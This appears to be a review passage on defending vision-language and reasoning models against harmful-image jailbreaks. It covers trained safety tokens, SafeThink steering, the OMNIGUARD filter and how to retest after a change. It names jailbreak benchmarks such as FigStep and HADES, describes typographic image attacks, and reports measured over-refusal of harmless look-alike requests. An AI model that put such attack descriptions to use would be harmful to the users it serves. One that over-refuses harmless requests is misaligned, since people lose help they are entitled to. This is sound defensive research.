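With text alone, the gap opened at about layer 9 and peaked near layer 20. The researchers call these the safety layers. With harmless-sounding text and harmful pictures, they found no clear gap in the same layers. This fits the view that models recognise harm less well in pictures. But pictures can differ in many ways, and those differences might hide a smaller one due to harm, so the layers may still contain information about it.

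The training set had 400 harmful images with refusals, 400 harmless images with similarly worded questions, and 200 general examples. One harmful example paired a picture of an injury with a question about how to make someone "into this", and one harmless example paired a picture of an aeroplane with a question about training someone to pilot "this". The model had to keep its original answers to the harmless examples. The table shows refusal rates with the artificial tokens.

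| Model | Harmful images refused | Ordinary harmless requests refused | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 24.8% → 81.9% | 0.25% → 0.5% | 38.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 19.0% → 65.6% | 0.5% → 1.75% | 16.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.7% → 52.0% | 0% → 1.5% | 4.5% |

The look-alikes pair pictures of flowers and fruit with questions worded like the harmful ones, and the researchers report no refusal rate for them without the tokens. With the tokens, Llama rarely refused ordinary requests but often refused harmless ones with suspicious wording. This problem became much worse when similarly worded harmless examples were left out of training. All three models then refused at least 90% of such questions, and the tokens also stopped fewer harmful images. Without those examples, the tokens had mostly learned to recognise the questions. Adding the tokens barely changed general ability,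 and Llama's MM-Vet score fell from 51.3 to 50.7.

Protection extended to kinds of harm not in the training data. In four new categories, including privacy and racial content, Llama's average refusal rate rose from about 29% to 81%. But nearly a fifth of all harmful images still got through in Llama, and nearly half in LLaVA.

Li, Yao and colleagues tested whether the additions had activated the safety layers by measuring how much the additions changed the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests. The hidden states of harmful requests changed more, and the difference grew from about layer 9 to layer 20. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the text mechanism now handles pictures. However, they had trained the additions to change the answers to harmful pictures and preserve the others, so a difference had to appear somewhere, and only its location is informative. Even the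 location is not conclusive, because two mechanisms can occupy the same layers. To show that the text mechanism produces the new refusals, the researchers would need to ablate the text refusal direction in those layers and check whether those refusals disappear.

### A short phrase in the first reasoning steps

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeThink, a method that steers a reasoning model without training it, using inserted text rather than a direction in the hidden states. A separate safety model scores each reasoning step from −1 to 1. If the score falls below 0, SafeThink discards the step, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" and samples new steps.

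The tests covered six reasoning models that take images. The table shows some of the largest reductions in attack success, one for each set of jailbreaks.

| Attack | Model | Without SafeThink | With SafeThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed jailbreaks with assorted images | LlamaV-o1 | 63.3% | 5.7% |
| HADES | R1-OneVision | 69.1% | 5.7% |
| FigStep | OpenVLThinker | 49.2% | 4.4% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Vision-R1 | 59.6% | 2.8% |

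The measure is strict, because an attack counted as successful if any of three responses contained harmful content in either the trace or the answer. In a further test of three models, the researchers let SafeThink intervene only during the first few reasoning steps, and most of the improvement came within the first three. This agrees with the finding that the opening of a trace can determine the outcome in distilled text models.

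The wording of the phrase mattered. "Wait, think again" didn't bring the reasoning above the safety threshold, and neither did drawing 20 samples of the next step and keeping the safest. The models rarely produced safe steps unless the trace mentioned safety. Since their weights hadn't changed, they must already have been able to respond to that cue, whether the attack came through text or an image. This is better evidence of a shared decision stage than a repair that involves training would be. It provides little evidence about recognition, because the separate safety model triggered the intervention.

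That dependence is also SafeThink's main weakness, because the method can't correct a harmful step that the safety model misses. It also doesn't intervene when a safe trace leads to an unsafe answer, which Lou and colleagues often found on FigStep. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, SafeThink left average accuracy unchanged at 63.5% and added less than a second per query. A stricter threshold of 0.3 lowered R1-OneVision's accuracy from 65.0% to 61.4%. Ghosal and colleagues did not measure how often the method makes a model refuse harmless requests that sound risky, and a mathematics test doesn't measure this.

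### One filter for text, images, video and audio

Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, built an external filter that accepts all four kinds of input. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on more than 210,000 examples. The filter labels each input safe or unsafe, names the type of harm and writes an explanation. Larger models wrote the explanations used in training.

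The researchers trained another copy of the 7-billion-parameter model on labels alone to see whether the explanations helped. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe inputs a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Input | Labels alone | Labels and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| Image | 74.0 | 75.2 |
| Video | 79.8 | 81.4 |
| Audio | 63.7 | 65.8 |

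The version trained on labels alone and the version trained with explanations both did better than the original model on single inputs. On combined inputs, the labels-only version lost accuracy on tests of video with text and audio with text, while the version trained with explanations gained accuracy on both and on images with text. A filter that improves on every separate input can therefore get worse when the harm depends on two inputs together, as in the paper's example of "I want to fly" with a picture of someone standing on a rooftop.

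Zhu and colleagues conclude that labels don't teach the understanding that such cases require. But the version trained on labels may instead have become more reluctant to flag inputs, without becoming worse at telling safe from unsafe. Zhu and colleagues report only accuracy for the combined tests, which they say they do when every example in a test is unsafe. A filter that flagged everything would score 100% on such a test.

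The researchers also trained the filter with one kind of input left out at a time. Its F1 score on images was 76.8 when images were left out and 78.3 when they were included. The corresponding scores were 76.6 and 78.9 for video, and 65.1 and 64.6 for audio. The paper's averages, which leave out audio, are 79.4 for new inputs and 81.8 for familiar ones. Including audio lowers them to 75.8 and 77.5, but the gap is small in both cases.

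These results suggest that one network can represent harm in much the same way across several types of input. But a filter that never trained on still images did train on video, which is a series of images, and one that never trained on audio did train on text with the same kind of content. A harder test would exclude both images and video from training.

The filter doesn't affect the protected model's abilities, but its mistakes can block harmless requests and let harmful ones through. The larger version correctly classified 88% of text examples and 80% of images. The filter also takes time to write an explanation. Zhu and colleagues say that inputs that mix several types in complicated ways remain difficult, partly because there is little public training data for them.

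### When the repair creates the link

A successful repair may create the connection that it seems to reveal. Suppose that a model refuses when

6t + pv > 5

where t is 1 if the text is harmful, v is 1 if the picture is harmful, and both are otherwise 0. If p = 3, the model answers requests with harmful pictures, because 3 is below the threshold. Text-only training that lowers the threshold to 2 fixes this, and harmless requests still score 0. Here the picture already fed into the same decision, and the repair made use of that.

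Now suppose p = 0. A harmful picture scores the same as a harmless one, so no threshold can separate them. Training on harmful pictures paired with refusals could raise p to 6. Researchers who then examined the model would find a single decision stage for text and pictures, but pictures would be connected to it only because of that training.

Results from repairs that train on harmful images, such as security tensors and *One Anchor for All*, therefore can't be used to tell the two cases apart. MARS and SafeThink involve no such training, so they are better evidence of an existing link.

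Text-only training is also informative, but it may reveal a shared representation of a concept rather than a shared refusal mechanism. A vision-language model learns to connect the word "cat" with pictures of cats. If developers train it on text to refuse all questions about cats, it may then refuse to discuss a photograph of one. That would show that it represents the word and the picture in a similar way, but not that it had a mechanism for refusing cats before the training. Similarly, text-only unlearning in LLaVA may have attached refusal to a representation of bombs that words and pictures already shared.

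Researchers could separate these explanations by computing the text refusal direction before a repair and ablating it afterwards. If the repaired model then answered harmful image prompts again, the repair would depend on the old mechanism. If it still refused them and kept its general ability, the training would probably have added another route to refusal. The same test would work on reasoning models that regain refusal after training on a small set of safety examples.

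### What to test again after a change

Balaji and colleagues warn that developers currently can't predict how far unlearning will transfer without testing it. That applies to the other repairs too, but not every change requires every test. What needs repeating depends on which part of the system has changed:

| Change | What to test again | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| New encoder and projector, frozen backbone | Every request that uses the new input, alone and combined with others | Results on text alone |
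| Any training of the backbone, including reasoning training | Every input, with and without reasoning | Nothing can be assumed |
| Reasoning mode switched on, same weights | Every input with reasoning, scoring both trace and answer | Results without reasoning |
| Steering or a learned input | Harmful and harmless requests of every kind it can affect, plus general ability | Results on inputs it leaves unchanged |
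| New or retrained filter | Missed harm and false alarms for every combination of inputs | The model's refusal rates without the filter |

The filter trained on labels shows that testing each input separately isn't enough. A system that accepts text with any selection of images, speech and video has eight combinations to test, or sixteen with reasoning on and off. Reasoning needs to be tested with each combination rather than once at the end, since even a blank image had opposite effects on the ordinary and thinking versions of Qwen3-VL-8B.

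For images, the harmful set should include explicit typed requests, harmful scenes with a neutral instruction, and requests written inside the image in several styles of lettering, since models that passed FigStep were still vulnerable to other lettering. Each harmful item needs a harmless partner with the same wording. Without these partners, a developer could mistake a model that refuses suspicious phrases for one that recognises harmful pictures. Adding a blank image to ordinary text requests can also reveal a change in the refusal threshold, and this check is easy to run because it needs no harmful pictures.
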